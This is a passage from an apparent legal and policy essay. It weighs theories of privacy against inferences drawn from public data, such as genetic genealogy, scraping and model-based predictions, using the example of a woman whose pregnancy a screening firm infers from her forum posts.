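An investigator can check 16 people individually. The researchers also calculated that a database covering 2% of a population could provide a third-cousin match for nearly everyone in that population. Consumer databases have grown a lot since 2018, but the police can't freely search all of them, so 60% is not their current success rate.

A breach can spread through the same family connections. In 2023, attackers used stolen passwords to get into about 14,000 accounts at the testing company 23andMe. They then used a feature that connected customers with their genetic relatives to copy information about roughly 6.9 million people. Most of this was profile and ancestry information, not raw genetic data. Those customers had chosen to be visible to relatives, but they could not control whether those relatives reused passwords.

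Consent and abandonment can't justify using a relative's DNA against someone who never took a test. If a man's cousin uploads her genome, she can waive her own claims but not his. The third-party doctrine doesn't fit well either, because he never gave her the information. The government's best argument against someone like Burns, whom police in Iowa traced through relatives' DNA, is that he never had a Fourth Amendment right in someone else's DNA, whatever it reveals about him. Courts generally let defendants assert only their own Fourth Amendment rights, so this argument will often succeed.

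### Does everyone else get a veto?

The strongest reply to people in this position is that the information is also about other people. Ruth's sister is going to be an aunt, which is news about her own life. If she needed Ruth's permission to share it, people would also need permission to write about their divorces or childhoods. Someone who wanted to upload her own DNA might have to ask hundreds of relatives, most of them strangers. No legal system could reasonably give Ruth that much control over what other people say about themselves.

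This is a reason not to let Ruth silence her sister, but a law could leave the sister free to post and still forbid a screening firm from using her post to tell Ruth's employer about a pregnancy. Maryland took a similar approach to DNA in 2021. People there may still upload their own genomes, but the police need a judge's approval before they use genealogy databases to find a suspect through relatives.

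Restricting the use of information is harder when what a person wants to know about herself also reveals something about someone else. Suppose Ruth's sister gives a model her genetic results and learns that she inherited a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. Ruth then has about a 50% chance of carrying it too. No law could prevent that inference about Ruth without keeping her sister from learning about her own health.

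## Should protection depend on exposure at all?

Ruth's sister posted her own news and Ruth posted nothing, but the screening firm can sell the same prediction it could have sold if Ruth had announced the pregnancy herself. Partly because of cases like this, several scholars think the law should stop treating exposure as decisive, though they disagree about what test should replace it. Others would keep something close to the present rule, because people have always been free to draw conclusions from what they can see.

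### What "public" means

In *The Public Information Fallacy*, Hartzog (2019) argues that American law has no settled definition of public information, even though calling something public often ends the argument about privacy. People use the word in three ways. It can describe how exposed something is, such as whether anyone could reach it or many people know it. It can be a label that an authority attaches, as with public records. Or it can just mean "not private", in which case a judge who says Ruth has no privacy in her posts because they are public is restating the conclusion instead of giving a reason for it.

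Ruth's posts are public in the sense that anyone could reach them, but few people know about them and no authority has released them. Hartzog points out that the first sense suits anyone who wants to justify surveillance, because it depends on who could have seen something rather than who did. That sense covers a great deal once models do the searching. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, shows ChatGPT's research mode finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. Anyone could have found the name there, but hardly anyone would have looked, and websites use such facts to verify people who forget their passwords.

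Courts have also treated facts as public because related information was already exposed. In *Moreno v. Hanford Sentinel* (2009), which Hartzog cites, a woman posted her opinions of the town of Coalinga on MySpace, and someone later disclosed her surname. A California appeals court held that her identity as the author was already public, noting that her page included her picture. Ruth posted no picture, but a company could argue that her writing style identifies her just as well.

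Hartzog wants judges to give more weight to obscurity and trust, because people rely on both when they decide what to share. Guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office comes closer to this, because it does not treat information as being in the public domain if finding it would take "unrealistic persistence or specialised knowledge". Ruth's pregnancy was not public on that test, since recognising it would take specialised knowledge, such as a midwife's, that most readers lack.

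The guidance is written around an average member of the public who is willing to run some searches, but that person can now paste the whole thread into a chatbot. If obscurity depends on how hard something is to find, better models will keep reducing it. Hartzog, however, regards calling something "public" as a value judgement, not a measurement, so a court could choose to protect the obscurity that people relied on when they posted, even after technology has removed it. The court would still have to decide which values matter most, and it couldn't use the concept of obscurity to weigh Ruth's privacy against a reporter's freedom to quote her.

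### Scraping as a privilege

Solove and Hartzog (2025) argue in *The Great Scrape* that public availability does not justify scraping personal data, a defence AI developers often use. EFF has argued that scraping is simply automated browsing, since a scraper records what a human visitor could have copied by hand. Solove and Hartzog reply that scale makes it a different kind of act, because copying by hand is too slow and expensive to produce a face database like Clearview's. They would treat the mass scraping of personal data as surveillance.

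They propose that organisations should be allowed to scrape personal data only when it serves the public interest. The benefits to society would have to outweigh the risks and be at least proportional to what the scraper gains. They oppose a total ban because it would cripple search engines, hamper journalists and researchers, and favour the biggest platforms, which could train models on their own users' data while smaller rivals had none. They don't trust consent either, because people click "accept" without understanding what they are agreeing to, and platforms could then sell the data to developers.

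A study of clinic waiting times using posts from Ruth's forum might meet that test. The screening firm would not, because Solove and Hartzog exclude mere conveniences such as workplace efficiency. A chatbot developer is a harder case. Its model may help millions of people, but Solove and Hartzog also want the public benefit to be specific, and nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model will be good for.

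They admit that people will disagree about what serves the public interest. Officials could end up deciding whose investigations count, though the proposed exemptions for journalists and academics would reduce that risk. The proposal also covers only automated mass collection, so it would not stop a landlord from copying Ruth's thread by hand and pasting it into a model.

### Norms of the setting

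Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the information ethics scholar Helen Nissenbaum, does cover the landlord. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) lists the main factors as the type of information, the social context, the recipient and the principle governing its transmission. For example, a doctor may share a patient's test result with a specialist in confidence, but not with the patient's bank.

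Ruth told a forum of commuters about a long wait, and they could read it and sympathise. The screening firm turned her complaint into a statement about her health and sold it to her employer. The new recipient, the payment and the change in content all count against the firm, and Ruth could object to them even if she had announced her pregnancy on the forum.

The main objection is that norms are contested and change with practice. Members of an open forum may not agree on whether strangers can quote them, let alone profile them. If employers screen applicants' posts for ten years, applicants will come to expect it, and the breach may become the norm. Expectations of privacy under *Katz* have the same weakness. Defenders of the theory can answer that people don't always accept a common practice, and that a court can judge the practice by the purpose of the setting. For example, people complain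 less freely on a forum where they expect to be profiled. But a judge would then have to decide what forums are for, which is no easier to agree on than the norms.

Some norms may be less contested than this suggests. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences about people from their ChatGPT histories, and asked 18 regular users to judge 215 of these inferences. The participants were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Even those who said they cared a lot about privacy were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so.

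That supports the theory's emphasis on who receives the information. But it is weak evidence about Ruth's forum, because these people were judging a service they had chosen to use, not a stranger who had profiled them from public posts.

### Why control over one's own data falls short

Most privacy law tries to give people control over their own data. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that this cannot work for inferences. People can't protect the right details if they don't know which harmless-looking ones will reveal something. A developer can also train a model on many people's data, find a pattern and apply it to someone who was never in the dataset. For example, a model might learn the signs of pregnancy from other women's posts and then find them in Ruth's.

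In *Your Digital Doppelgänger*, Grant (2026) similarly describes privacy law as assuming that data starts with a person and moves outward, so lawyers look for the moment when it reached the wrong people. There may be no such moment with an inference, because Ruth never disclosed the fact.

The settings that AI companies offer have the same limitation. Mireshghallah and Li, who sorted privacy incidents involving language models into five kinds, noted that when a model infers a personal attribute, the victim is typically someone other than the model's user. Ruth can opt out of having her own chats used for training, but she can't opt out of a chat that somebody else has about her. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. Inferring attributes,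 gathering scattered facts and leaks through AI agents together made up less than 8%.

Solow-Niederman would regulate the relationships among the organisations that collect data, the organisations that process it and the people affected. Paul Ohm's 2021 Jotwell review of a draft describes some of the remedies. Regulators might look harder at mergers that give a company more computing power, or act against platforms that prohibit scraping but fail to detect it. Solow-Niederman also suggested in the draft that Facebook could have sued Clearview under the federal hacking law, but such a suit looks less promising since the Ninth Circuit's 2022 decision in *hiQ*.

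These remedies target companies that amass data and build their own models. They might hinder another company like Clearview, but Ruth's screening firm can rent a model for a few dollars without a merger. A regulator following this approach today would probably also have to cover the developer that rents out the model.

Ohm raises a more basic difficulty in Jotwell, which is that inference can serve science as well as cause harm. The retailer Target once used changes in customers' shopping to predict which of them were pregnant. A public health researcher might use much the same method to find out which women miss prenatal care. Solow-Niederman's draft left some of the hard questions about how to tell scientific inference from harmful inference to later work.

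### The case for free inference

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that drawing an inference from legitimately obtained information never violates anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim the technical details of his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on publicly available databases and discovers that people who own that truck usually vote Republican. He concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones wanted to keep his vote private and did not know it could be inferred from his truck. But he chose to talk about the truck, and Tim obtained everything else legitimately. Mainz argues that if every step was acceptable, it is difficult to see how the result could be wrong.

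The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree because they think people give up privacy only in what they intend to make public. In their example, Annabel, an actress, posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs for research, not knowing that it reveals a rare genetic disorder. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. On their view, the researcher violated Annabel's right to privacy, and the firm violated Ruth's for the same reason.

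They accept the awkward consequence that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced the disorder from her stories, he would infringe her right just by making the effort, provided he knew she was trying to keep it private. Mainz thinks this shows their view is mistaken. On their view, if Tim knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion about Jones's vote, he would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck.

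Mainz is persuasive about private thoughts, since nobody could enforce a law against what a midwife concludes. But the researcher in the other example also told the newspapers. Mainz compares inferences to racist thoughts, which may not violate anyone's rights, although acting on them by discriminating against someone can. By that comparison, the firm might be free to infer that Ruth is pregnant but not to sell that inference to her employer.

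The argument also depends on how the firm got the data. Mainz does not defend inferences from illegitimately obtained information, so the principle does not cover the stolen clinic records. For public posts, it leaves open what makes scraping legitimate, which is the point Solove and Hartzog dispute. Mainz rightly adds that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online, but this doesn't mean they know what a company will infer. Cambridge Blog's *harm and power in the information economy* (2024) compares this to a puzzle in which people may remember each piece they handed over but never see the picture that a company assembles.

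The case for free inference is also practical. A reporter may compare a minister's declared income with photographs of the minister's yacht, and an insurer may notice that a man claiming for a broken back has just posted a marathon time. Both infer something the person meant to hide. If people could veto inferences from their public posts, those with the most to hide would benefit most. Much of this work also needs data in bulk. Solove and Hartzog quote the journalist Julia Angwin as saying that reporters need "access to large quantities of public data" to cover platforms and technology.

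An exposure rule is also easier to follow. A reporter can check whether a page opens without a password, but can't so easily tell whether copying it fits a forum's norms or serves the public interest. Kerr defends the third-party doctrine partly because it gives police this kind of certainty. Hartzog would object that appeals to "public" information are often guesswork, which seems only half right. The rule is fairly clear about facts that a page states, but unclear when a court has to decide whether a fact that no page states, such as Ruth's pregnancy, is public.

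These arguments count against any law that forbids people to draw a conclusion. They are weaker against a law that lets a firm draw the conclusion but requires it to justify the result or restricts what it does next, though such laws have their own problems.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a new right in data protection law. It would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. The organisation would have to explain in advance:

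1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable.

In Vienna, Ruth can already see and correct the firm's prediction. The proposed right would also make the firm defend its method before using it. The firm would struggle to explain why it is acceptable to assess an employee using complaints about a tram, or why a pregnancy is relevant to whether she should keep her job.

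One objection is that accurate inferences may do the most harm, since Ruth can deny a false report but can't do much about a true one. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study objected to correct inferences because they wanted the fact hidden or thought the system didn't need it. This objection would be serious for a rule that tested only for accuracy. It is less of a problem for Wachter and Mittelstadt, because their first two requirements apply however accurate the inference is.

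The third requirement has a different weakness. To show that its model can detect pregnancy, the firm would need to test it on women it already knew were pregnant, so it would have to collect more health data. It would also have to choose how to measure accuracy, and overall accuracy is a poor measure when a trait is rare.

The other common objection is that compliance would take too much work. People have an enormous number of conversations with chatbots, and no developer could justify every inference in advance. The duty is more realistic for an organisation that relies on an inference to make a decision about someone. Even then, a landlord with two flats would have to write the same kind of justification as a bank, and many landlords would probably not disclose that they had asked a model.

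### Regulating harm instead of data

In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that the law should stop sorting data by how sensitive it is. He contends that lawmakers can't decide anything meaningful by looking only at the data itself, and that protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring the data.

This would avoid a difficulty European courts created in *OT*, because nobody would have to decide whether Ruth's post about the syrup is health data. A linguist could study her word for a bread roll under light rules, while a firm that used the same posts to report on her to her employer would face strict ones. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already works much like this.

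Aggarwal (2024), in *autonomy v autonomy in information*, similarly suggests that it may be better to regulate harmful uses, because restricting inferences as such may prevent future benefits along with the harms. Aggarwal thinks this approach may suit some industries better than others and calls privacy "essentially contested". People also disagree about harm. Ruth may feel wronged when a stranger works out that she is pregnant, even if he never acts on it. A rule about harmful uses would probably give her no claim against him. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Mainz quotes, would see nothing wrong with that outcome, because she held that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him".

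Enforcement is a bigger problem. An employer who lets Ruth's contract lapse is unlikely to explain why, and she may never learn that a report existed. Solove and Hartzog argue that the law should often step in when someone scrapes the data, because later uses are harder to control. Solove's proposal allows this because it also counts the risks of collection. But when someone copies the forum, a regulator may not know whether a linguist or a screening firm will use the copy. A rule strict enough to stop the firm at that stage would also stop the linguist, unless the linguist could show in advance that the project was harmless.

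### Rummaging by the police

*Digital Rummaging* (Ferguson, 2024) proposes a test for government searches, to be used alongside *Katz* and the older rule against physical intrusion. Before the American Revolution, British officers could use general warrants to rummage through homes for evidence of any crime. Ferguson thinks the Fourth Amendment is really about fear of this power, and would find a violation whenever police seek "otherwise secured information in an unparticularized or overbroad manner". A court would consider how arbitrary the police power was and whether officers went beyond what first justified the search. It would also consider whether they intruded on interests the Constitution protects, such as the security of homes and papers, and how much embarrassing private information they exposed. Police could fail this test even with a warrant.

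Suppose an agency copies Ruth's whole forum and asks a model which members are pregnant. The agency has no suspect or crime in mind, so it is rummaging in the ordinary sense. Ferguson's test handles this case more easily than the mosaic theory does, because a judge could object to the breadth of the question without deciding how many posts are too many. In his approach to data scanning, Kerr also considers what the police asked, but mainly to measure how much they exposed. Ferguson's test would protect Ruth less if an officer had a reason to suspect her of something and read only her thread, because that would be a targeted inquiry, however much the model inferred from it.

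The words "otherwise secured" may also exclude public posts. Ferguson applies the test to police cameras that watch the outside of a home for months, so the test is not limited to things out of public view. But the Fourth Amendment lists houses, not forums. Ruth could argue that her posts are among her "papers". If a court replied that papers are not secure once anyone can read them, her case would again depend on exposure.
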